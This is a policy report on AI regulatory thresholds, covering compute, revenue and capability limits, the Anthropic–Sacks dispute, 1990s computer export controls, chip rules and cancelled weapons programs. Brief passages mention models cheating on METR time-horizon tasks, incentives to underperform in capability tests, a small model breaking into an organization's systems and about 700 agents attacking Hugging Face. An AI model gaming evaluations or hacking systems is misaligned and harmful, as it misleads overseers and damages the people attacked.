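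Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator can find a company's revenue and research spending in its audited accounts, and the company usually knows well in advance that it will pass a limit on either. Such a rule can apply to everything the company builds, including small models and those it keeps for internal use. It would therefore suit cases like the one in which, according to Anthropic's witness in California, a "non frontier model" broke into a real organization's systems.

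A company might try to avoid a developer test by training its models in a separate firm, so it makes sense to count affiliates together, as California does. It might also dispute which of its research is AI research. The spending limit is useful because a laboratory can train dangerous models before it sells anything. But the assumption that only rich companies can build such models goes out of date. The start-up's model is as capable as one that was probably built with a far larger budget a year earlier.

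Measuring capability directly avoids the question of how much compute or money a dangerous model needs. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) calls on AI companies to spend a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the post, GPT-6 Astra scores 169. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a model would reach 205 in about two and a half years.

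The number 205 shows how hard it is to connect a score to a level of danger. ptd apparently reached it by comparing the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the $3–6 billion cost of a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and assuming that danger doubles every five points. The gap of 36 points is about seven doublings, or a factor of roughly 150. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, but any legislature that writes a score into law has to make a similar one.

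A capability score also gives developers less certainty, because they learn the result only after training and the people who maintain an index can change it by adding tests. A developer that wants to stay under the limit has a reason not to get the best performance out of its model in testing. Even honest testers may disagree. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended so much on how it treated cheating that a legal limit of 40 hours would have covered the model under one method but not another. Once models score near the top of every test in the index, the regulator needs new tests.

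### Distillation and computation at use

The start-up's model could have caught up in several ways. In the simplest case, the start-up used better algorithms, and the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is all the compute that went into the model. But if it trained the model on the outputs of a larger one, that figure leaves out most of the compute the result depends on.

EU guidelines partly deal with this. They use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to separate general-purpose models from other AI. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, developers of distilled or quantized versions of models above that threshold must include the original's compute in their total. (A quantized model is a copy that stores its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.) If California's threshold worked the same way, and the start-up's model had been distilled from one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the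 total would be 3.4 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover it.

The start-up's compute total depends heavily on what the rule includes. A model with a trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so producing 100 billion tokens for the start-up to train on takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the law counts only that, the start-up's total rises by half a percent. Counting the larger model's whole training run would raise the total more than eightfold, but it would do the same for any weak phone app distilled from that model. The start-up may not know the right figure, because developers often keep their training compute secret. If it copied a rival's model against the rival's terms of service, it also has a reason to conceal the distillation.

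Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to produce answers. A model can do better if it works on a problem for longer, or tries many solutions and keeps the best. Suppose the start-up's model matches last year's frontier only when it spends a hundred times the usual computation on each answer. A capability test at the usual setting would miss the danger, but a criminal with enough money could pay for the extra computation.

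In the newsletter issue *AI #172*, Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that developers consider the computation used to run a model when they decide whether it has crossed a safety threshold. They would test the model at several levels of computation and project the results to higher levels, stating how uncertain the projection is. This is more useful than adding that computation to the legal total, because the amount depends on the customer and can change every day. The test results go out of date when computation gets cheaper or someone finds a better way to use it. Mowshowitz also thinks developers should publish a new safety assessment when they release a mode that uses far more computation.

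### The dispute over a federal line

The US debate over where to set the threshold is now about who should bear the cost of regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework that would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, if they also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

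In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, conceded in a post that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

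Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive again called for federal legislation. He noted that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute that leading models take, and argued that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Anthropic argues that a higher threshold misses powerful models. The best evidence is Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. After the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, Anthropic similarly told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that the model was not in the 10²⁶ class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's account.

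Sacks and Anthropic are measuring from different points. Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is far from the current frontier, and the gap will widen if training budgets grow. But a model trained with that much compute today is more capable than one from 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the equivalent of President Biden's 2023 threshold is now below 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so 10²⁵ is already too high for anyone who thought real danger began at that threshold.

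The claim about small companies is weaker, at least against the June framework, which would exempt a start-up with modest revenue and research spending. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill kept this exemption, Sacks's objection applies mainly to companies that are already large. The objection is stronger against the EU's presumption, which has no such exemption.

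The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will pass it over time. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, certify their compliance every year, maintain a security program and engage an independent evaluator. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Stricter requirements like these would make it more important that the threshold covers the right companies.

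Sacks had also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency meant to supervise them, and that many industries do well under safety regulation. Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz mainly objects to the limits on state law and the high burden of proof for blocking a model, neither of which depends on the compute threshold.

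Anthropic's combination would exempt the start-up in the example no matter how dangerous its model was. The low compute threshold helps only with large companies' smaller models.

### Compute as a first filter

Much of the conflict goes away if crossing the compute threshold has only mild consequences. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP might have to notify the regulator and run a standard set of capability tests. The expensive duties would apply only if the tests found dangerous abilities. Most small companies would then only have to file a form and spend a few weeks on testing.

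Compute is well suited to this limited role. A developer has to plan and pay for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use months before there is a model to test. The regulator can check that figure against the developer's bills for chips or cloud services. Capability tests take much more work, and nobody could run them on every model on the internet. Regulators therefore need an easier way to choose which models to test, and the EU's experience suggests that compute can be used for this before training ends.

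A filter also doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as a threshold that permanently settles a developer's duties, because covering a harmless model only leads to an unnecessary test. The regulator can therefore set the filter well below the level at which it expects danger, which makes it last longer. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the compute required halves every eight months, a model with that capability can fall below a filter set at 10²⁶ FLOP after 16 months, and below one set at 10²⁵ after about 43. If it halves every 3.6 months, the 10²⁵ filter lasts only about 19 months, so the regulator would still have to move it soon.

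A low compute threshold may also be easier to enact if the duties it triggers are light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law.

The tests for models above the threshold also need harder tasks as models improve, and enough computation to show what a determined user could achieve. For models below the threshold, the regulator needs other sources of information, such as incident reports and warnings from employees or outside researchers, and the power to act on them. The EU's designation procedure provides that power. An American version would have to apply regardless of a developer's revenue, or it would again miss the start-up's model.

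## What happened when the United States controlled computers by a performance number?

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programs. Exporters needed a license to sell a computer to countries such as China and Russia if its rated speed was above a set limit. Officials raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years, but a law passed in 1997 required them to use a measure of speed that soon became inaccurate for real machines. They also began basing the limit on the computers manufacturers were about to sell, with little analysis of what a foreign military could do with them.

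### The rating and the country tiers

The controls used a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran export controls, sets out the calculation. An exporter worked out how many arithmetic operations each processor could complete per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers, and combined the results for all the processors. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds, so 900 million 32-bit operations per second came to 600 MTOPS. The exporter could calculate this from the machine's specifications, without running a program on it.

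The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, could buy computers up to 10,000 MTOPS. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

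The limits for Tier 3 changed as follows, according to the bureau's notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The tiers did not exist yet in the period covered by the first two rows, so those rows show the level at which any computer counted as a "supercomputer". The last column shows a separate duty, begun in 1998, to notify the government before a sale.

| Rule published | License needed above (MTOPS, civilian buyers) | Advance notice needed above (MTOPS) |
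|---|---|---|
| Before February 1994 | 195 | None |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | None |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | None |
| February 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from 23 January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from 14 August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from 20 March 2001 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

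Until October 2000, the license limit for military buyers changed with the notice level. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. The notice from the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) set the last of these limits.

The rise from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS is about ten doublings, or one every ten months on average, which is about half as fast as frontier training compute doubles now. But the increases were very uneven. In 1996 the bureau wanted a policy that would last 18 to 24 months, but its limit of 7,000 MTOPS stood for three and a half years. The limit then rose 27-fold in under three years.

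### Why the limits aged

The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study. It concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective, according to a 1998 description by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress. The bureau had determined that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had many strategic uses. A useful limit therefore had to lie between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, a range of only half a doubling in performance.

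Improvements in ordinary processors eliminated that margin. By August 1999 the civilian limit was 12,300 MTOPS, already above the level at which the government saw strategic uses. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, most new desktop computers in 2004 performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. An office computer could therefore exceed the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

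Computers of a given speed kept their military uses even as newer machines became faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A foreign air force could do the same work on any later machine of that speed. When the government raised its limit, it accepted that it could no longer prevent such uses.

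Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, well above the license limit of 28,000. A research center in India, a Tier 3 country, had one. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, so about twenty would reach 70,000 if linking them lost no performance. The government controlled each machine separately, so it could not stop a buyer from acquiring enough of them to build a cluster.

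Government experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications, though a little more slowly. The State Department probably had the better argument about nuclear weapons design, because a weapons laboratory can usually wait longer for a result.

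The rating also became unreliable. It depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors, so two equally capable computers could fall on opposite sides of the limit. Experts who met in December 1997 found that the actual performance of delivered systems varied from the calculated figure by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

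### The 180-day wait

Senator Cochran recalled at a U.S. Senate hearing that Congress acted after Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes obtained American supercomputers. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, enacted in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Previously, civilian sales of computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS had needed no government review, according to the bureau's notice in the Federal Register (1998). If the Defense, Energy or State Department or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license.

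Under the act reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the President could raise the notice level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The license limit for civilian buyers could rise without this wait.

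As a result, each new notice level was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian license limit in August 1999, but the matching notice level of 6,500 MTOPS did not take effect until 23 January 2000. Nine days later, the President announced the next increase, to 12,500 (Federal Register, 2000). That level took effect on 14 August, eleven days after the White House had announced another increase. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the next notice level at 28,000 from 26 February 2001, but 85,000 replaced it 22 days later.

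The practical burden was modest, because a civilian sale between the two levels needed only a form and a ten-day wait. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how the rules covered an Apple desktop computer until January 2000. But "ban" is too strong a word for civilian sales, since the license limit for those buyers was already 12,300 MTOPS.

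Computer makers still wanted a faster process. CCIA (2000), an industry association, asked Congress to eliminate or drastically reduce the delay, and a House bill, *HR 3680*, would have cut it to 30 days. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a committee leader defended the notices, arguing that the government needed to see where American high-performance computers were going. In October 2000 Congress set the delay at 60 days. The next report went to Congress on 19 January 2001, and its notice level took effect on 20 March, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computer Export*.

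### Market forecasts in place of military analysis

The wait was supposed to give Congress time to study the President's reasons, but the reports contained little on military use. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on computers between the old civilian limit and the new one. Defense officials told GAO they took their information from that study because they lacked the resources to do their own review.

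The government had based the 28,000 MTOPS limit on the market. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher. They chose the 190,000 limit the same way; it was roughly the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The President's report listed ten companies and predicted that such servers would be widely available by early 2002.

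GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked the prediction by calling the companies. Only one, Unisys, was making the server in May 2002, and some of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from industry representatives, who warned that foreign competitors would otherwise take the market. The Commerce Department did not check it with a formal study of foreign supply, and senior officials said they lacked the resources for such studies. There also seemed to be little hurry, since the department's own data showed that in 2001 it received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one.

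The stakes justified more work. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had found that even machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the government's view of what it could control had determined the new limit.

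The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism of the analysis but maintained that nobody could control such computers effectively any more. That may well have been true, but a government that gives up a control because it no longer works still needs to know what its rivals will gain, so that it can prepare other defenses. GAO had recommended this kind of assessment since 1998, but the Defense Department had not completed one by 2002.

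### A new measure in 2006

By 2000, officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS was outdated, yet it remained in use for more than five years afterward. One reason was that Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 act, which let the President change the number but not the unit. In December 2001 the European Union proposed dropping MTOPS from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls. The United States refused, partly because its own law required MTOPS.

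Nobody had an obviously better measure either. The State Department said in 2002 that agencies and companies had spent over 15 years looking for one. It thought the leading candidate, a count of floating-point operations adjusted for the type of machine, had the same problems as MTOPS and would favor some vendors.

The Wassenaar countries nevertheless adopted a measure of that kind, called adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States followed in April 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a machine could reach with 0.83 teraflops of vector processors or 2.5 teraflops of ordinary ones. The rule was therefore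 three times as strict for specialized hardware as for chips that anyone could buy and link together.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export an AI chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and MTOPS did not measure it.

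But a chip that fell below either limit was exempt. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the faster H100, followed in 2023. Both kept the original chips' full processing performance for AI work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

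The Commerce Department replaced the rule in October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 appeared. The new rule dropped the interconnect limit and kept the performance figure, now called total processing performance. Any chip with a figure of 4,800 or more needs a license. The department also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a license if its total processing performance is 1,600 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could avoid the license requirement by cutting an H100 into four chips of about 3,950 each, which the customer could join again. The density test covers these smaller chips because each would have the same density as the whole H100, about 19.

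| Nvidia chip | Interconnect (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Exempt | Covered |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19 | Exempt | Covered |
| H20 | 900 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | Exempt | Exempt |

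Nvidia designed the H20 after the second rule, which also has a milder set of controls. These start at a total of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a total of at least 1,600. The H20 is just below both thresholds. Its fast memory and interconnect make it good at running finished models, and neither of the 2023 measures includes them.

### What carries over to training thresholds

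A legislature that writes a unit of measurement into a statute may be unable to remove it when it stops working. California's act defines a frontier model by a number of operations, as Congress defined a controlled computer in MTOPS. If training compute becomes a poor guide to danger, an agency that can change only the number will be stuck with the measure, as the Commerce Department was with MTOPS. An AI law could avoid this by letting the regulator change the measure too.

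AI models can work in groups, much as computers can be combined into clusters. A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, but the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents working together. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model without adding to its training compute. Performance density worked against splitting chips because a small piece of a chip has the same density as the whole. Nobody has found a similar property of AI models that would show what a large group of them can do.

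GAO's criticism applies to any proposal to raise a threshold on the grounds that too many companies exceed it. Counting the models above 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier than finding out how they could be misused, so a regulator under pressure will tend to rely on the count. Congress asked for the harder analysis, but the new limits took effect even though the reports it received lacked that analysis. Requiring an analysis of the danger would be more effective if the waiting period could not start until the report was complete.

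A delay would affect AI compute thresholds differently, however. Hardware progress made the export limits too strict, so the government reviewed more sales than it needed to during the 180 days. Better training methods make a compute threshold too lax, so if a legislature imposes the same wait before lowering it, dangerous models go unregulated in the meantime. It would make more sense to let a regulator lower a threshold quickly and require a longer review before raising it.

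The comparison is also limited because a computer is a traded product, while a training run happens inside a company. Anyone can work out a computer's rating from its specifications, and customs officers can stop the computer at the border. A regulator can't work out from a finished model how much compute went into training it, and so depends on the developer's records. A new training method can also spread through a research paper, with no shipment to inspect.

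In other ways, the AI regulator has an easier job. Export controls stop working once buyers can get the same machine elsewhere, which is why officials cared so much about foreign supply. A duty to test a model or report an incident is still useful when a foreign company has an equally capable model. Exported computers were also hard to track after the sale. In 2002, the Commerce Department had more than 700 overdue checks on computers in China, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. A domestic AI developer stays within the regulator's reach after training ends, so the regulator can later test a model that seemed harmless when new.

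## What do weapons programs built on outdated threat estimates show?

Armed forces design weapons around estimates of what an enemy will be able to do, and a weapon can take ten years or more to arrive. The United States spent over $6 billion on three weapons and cancelled them before they entered service, partly because the threat estimate behind each was out of date. Evidence that the threat had changed was available about two years or more before each cancellation. But two of the weapons also worked badly, and the third was short of money.

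### A gun that could not reach the helicopters

The US Army began the Sergeant York program in February 1977 to protect its tanks from Soviet aircraft with a pair of radar-directed 40 mm guns on a tank chassis. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) puts the planned purchase at 614 vehicles for $4.04 billion. The guns could fire about four kilometers, compared with an effective range of 1.2 kilometers for the Vulcan, the 1960s gun they were meant to replace.

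According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Army Air Defense for Forward Areas* (1986), most analysts in 1972 believed that the Soviet Union had no helicopters able to attack tanks. By 1975 they credited it with 200, and by 1985 with about 1,300. The newest missile on these helicopters had a range of five to seven kilometers.

Stars and Stripes (1985) reports that the Pentagon had begun to rethink the gun's job before the Army chose a contractor in 1981. Intelligence reports from the war in Afghanistan had described helicopters that could hover six kilometers from a target and fire guided missiles. James Ambrose, the under secretary of the Army, said the Army had openly warned that a gun with a four-kilometer range could not hit anything at six. The Army also argued that the six-kilometer threat was largely theoretical, because Soviet pilots would struggle to hit anything from that far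 away over Europe's hills and under its clouds. Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometers the standard for judging the gun, but nobody extended the gun's range.

In May 1981 the Army hired Ford Aerospace to finish the design. In 1982 and 1983 it ordered 146 guns at target prices totalling $789 million. In the last tests, in spring 1985, the helicopters playing the enemy could hover up to six kilometers away, and they destroyed the force the gun was supposed to protect. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program that August, after the Army had received 64 guns. By then the response lag was more than four years, and it continued after the cancellation because the Army still had no weapon that could do the job.

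Building more guns would not have helped. An air-defense weapon has to stay about a kilometer behind the tanks to survive. If its range is *R* kilometers and a helicopter hovers *s* kilometers beyond the tanks, the weapon can protect a stretch of front of width

w = 2√(R² − (s + 1)²)

An air-defense weapon with a range of eight kilometers, placed one kilometer behind the tanks it protects, covers 10.6 kilometers of front against a helicopter five kilometers from the tanks, but only 7.7 against one at six. Hills also hide more of the distant helicopters. The Congressional Budget Office therefore estimated that a battalion holding five kilometers of front would need about four such weapons against helicopters at five kilometers and seven or eight at six, so one more kilometer of enemy range nearly doubled the requirement. The Sergeant York had a range of four kilometers, so it could not reach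 any helicopter more than three kilometers from the tanks.

The Army was partly right about the terrain. A randomly placed defender had only a 21% chance of a clear view of a helicopter hovering 20 meters up and six kilometers away, and terrain that hid the helicopter would also block the pilot's view of the defender. But this average understates the danger, because the pilot could choose where to hover, with help from observers on the ground.

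The gun had serious faults of its own. Officials familiar with the tests told Stars and Stripes that its software could never distinguish hovering helicopters from trees and hills. Connor (1984), a GAO official, testified to the Senate that the gun broke down so often during a planned 4,000-mile durability test that it travelled less than 300 miles. The summary for Congress noted only that the Army had conducted fewer test events than planned.

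The Sergeant York would have failed against helicopters at six kilometers even if it had been perfectly reliable, and its unreliability might well have made it fail at three. Weinberger called its failure to hit distant helicopters one of the major reasons for canceling the program, so the outdated threat estimate deserves a large share of the blame, but the program could have collapsed even with an accurate one.

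Ford's warranty shows another way an old requirement does damage. It obliged the company to meet the contract's specifications under controlled conditions but did not cover performance against a realistic enemy. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications that the Army tested. Ford could have met all 163 and still delivered a gun that did not protect tanks, just as an AI developer can comply fully with a rule whose assumptions no longer hold.

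### A landing vehicle and a scout helicopter

The Marine Corps began the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) program around 1990 to carry Marines from ship to shore and then fight on land. The existing vehicle had to launch within two miles of the beach. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle* (2009) explains that the EFV was to launch from 25 miles out so that the ships could stay over the horizon, where enemy fire was less likely to reach them.

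In 2006 Hezbollah hit an Israeli ship with a C-802 cruise missile, which has a maximum range of 75 miles. By April 2009 the Congressional Research Service (2009) had relayed to Congress the concern that a distance of 25 miles might no longer protect the fleet. Keeping the ships out of the missile's range would have meant sending the vehicles across three times as much open water.

The requirement stood until the Marine Corps cancelled the vehicle in January 2011, after spending about $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Marine Corps Amphibious Combat Vehicle (ACV)* (2018) attributes the cancellation to poor reliability in operational tests and excessive cost growth, and does not list missile range as a reason. The 25-mile distance may have contributed indirectly, because a vehicle that has to cross that much sea and then fight on land is harder to build than one that crosses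 two miles. But the Marines would probably have bought the EFV if it had been cheap and reliable, regardless of the missile threat.

The Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA) is the clearest case of a changed threat. The US Army began the program in 2018 to build a crewed scout helicopter with more range and firepower than the Apache, and hoped to field it in the early 2030s. On 8 February 2024, about two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Army announced that it would cancel the program. Defense News' *US Army spent billions on a new helicopter that now will never fly* (2024) quotes General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, as saying the war had shown that aerial reconnaissance "has fundamentally changed". Sensors and weapons on drones and in space had become more common, longer-ranged and cheaper. The Army planned to use uncrewed aircraft and sensors for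 most armed scouting instead.

Whitcomb (2024), in *US Army ends Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft program*, puts spending on the program at about $2 billion, while GAO puts it at about $2.6 billion. The budget also played a part in the decision, which the Army said it made "in a resource-constrained environment" (The Washington Times, 2024). The official explanation that warfare had changed deserves some suspicion, because generals would rather give that reason than say the Army cannot afford the helicopter. Still, the Army said it would spend more on uncrewed aircraft, which is consistent with that explanation.

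| | Sergeant York | EFV | FARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun | 1977 | Around 1990 | 2018 |
| Load-bearing assumption | Helicopters attack from within the gun's reach | Ships are much safer 25 miles offshore | Scouting needs a crewed helicopter |
| What changed | Helicopters could fire from 6 km | A 75-mile missile hit a ship | Drones and sensors became cheap and far-reaching |
| Evidence available | By 1981 | 2006 | 2022 |
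| Cancelled | August 1985 | January 2011 | February 2024 |
| Spent | $1.2 billion, expected to reach $1.8 billion | About $3 billion | $2 to 2.6 billion |
| Share owed to the old estimate | Large | Small, perhaps more indirectly | Probably most |

The Sergeant York figures come from *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The higher figure includes claims that suppliers made after the cancellation.

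Three cancelled programs cannot show how often threat estimates fail, because the sample excludes weapons that adapted in time and weapons that entered service with outdated requirements. The second group may be large. DOT&E (2022), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, complained in its review of fiscal year 2020 that many systems leave the production line with requirements that are "decades-old and no longer capture the threat or warfighter needs".

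### Requirements that never settle

An army can also fail by switching programs too often. FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD* lists four successive programs to defend American troops near the front from aircraft: Mauler, Roland, the Sergeant York and ADATS. The government cancelled all four over three decades, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion.

ADATS was meant to be a quick replacement for the Sergeant York. The Army chose it in November 1987, partly because a Canadian factory was already producing it. GAO's *Air Defense Antitank System* gives an early estimate of $11.2 million per unit, compared with a little over $6 million for the Sergeant York. ADATS also had not shown that it could meet its requirements, and the law blocked new procurement money until the system passed the Army's tests.

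The Army wanted to spend another $200 million to finish 263 Sergeant Yorks, about as much as cancelling the program was likely to cost. Weinberger refused, although he maintained that the gun was better than any existing one. The Army's plan would have made sense as a stopgap if the guns had been dependable. Because they broke down so often, his decision is harder to fault, but it left soldiers with the Vulcan, which was even further out of date.

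The Marines had similar trouble after cancelling the EFV. They promised a successor in four years, while Navy and Pentagon officials thought 2024 was the earliest possible date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)* (2011). Defense Industry Daily's *Marine APCs* reports that the Marines shelved a version for light use in water in June 2013, then revived it with more demanding requirements and presented it to industry in July 2014. In March 2018 they were still waiting to replace a 40-year-old vehicle.

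Ambitious requirements can make a weapon unaffordable from the start. The Sergeant York had to have long range and work in all weather, so it became a computer-controlled gun instead of a simple one, and the radar and its electronics accounted for 55% of the unit cost. Lewis, who led the original team, told Stars and Stripes that dropping the last 5% of performance might have saved $2 million a gun. He doubted that anyone would fund a weapon designed "to do just 70 percent of the job".

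Threats can also shrink. In 1994, GAO's *Battlefield Automation* questioned whether an air-defense network designed during the Cold War still needed to track so many aircraft at once.

AI regulators could make the same mistake. A developer that has to meet a new testing standard every month may never finish a test, and a regulator that waits for a perfect standard leaves the old one in force. A sensible compromise is to name the assumptions behind each requirement in advance, reopen the requirement immediately when one of them fails, and save other improvements for the next scheduled revision.

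### Threat reports and critical intelligence parameters

The Defense Department now does this in two steps. First, intelligence analysts write a threat report for each major program, describing the enemy weapons it is likely to face during its life. An intelligence organization outside the program office checks and approves the report, which is why a guidebook from the Department of Defense (2021) calls it a *validated* threat report. The analysts update the report as the program moves from design to production and use.

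Most changes in such a report don't affect any given weapon. So the program office also picks a few critical intelligence parameters, each a specific enemy capability with a set value beyond which the weapon might no longer work as intended. Examples include the range of a missile, the frequency of a radar and the thickness of a tank's armor. Intelligence agencies watch these capabilities in particular. If an enemy crosses a set value, the agencies notify the program office and the officials responsible for the requirement, who must reassess the program. They can change the weapon's design or tactics, accept the risk, or recommend ending the program.

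Department of Defense Instruction 5000.86 requires programs to use intelligence in every phase of acquisition, and directs program staff to manage all potential threats and focus on these parameters.

For the Sergeant York, one parameter could have been the distance from which a Soviet helicopter can destroy a tank, set at three kilometers. Reports from Afghanistan gave a longer range before Ford got its contract. The Pentagon already had those reports, but with this parameter, officials would have had to decide whether to buy a longer-range missile instead before committing $789 million to production. The Pentagon's own director of land warfare programs had favored such a missile.

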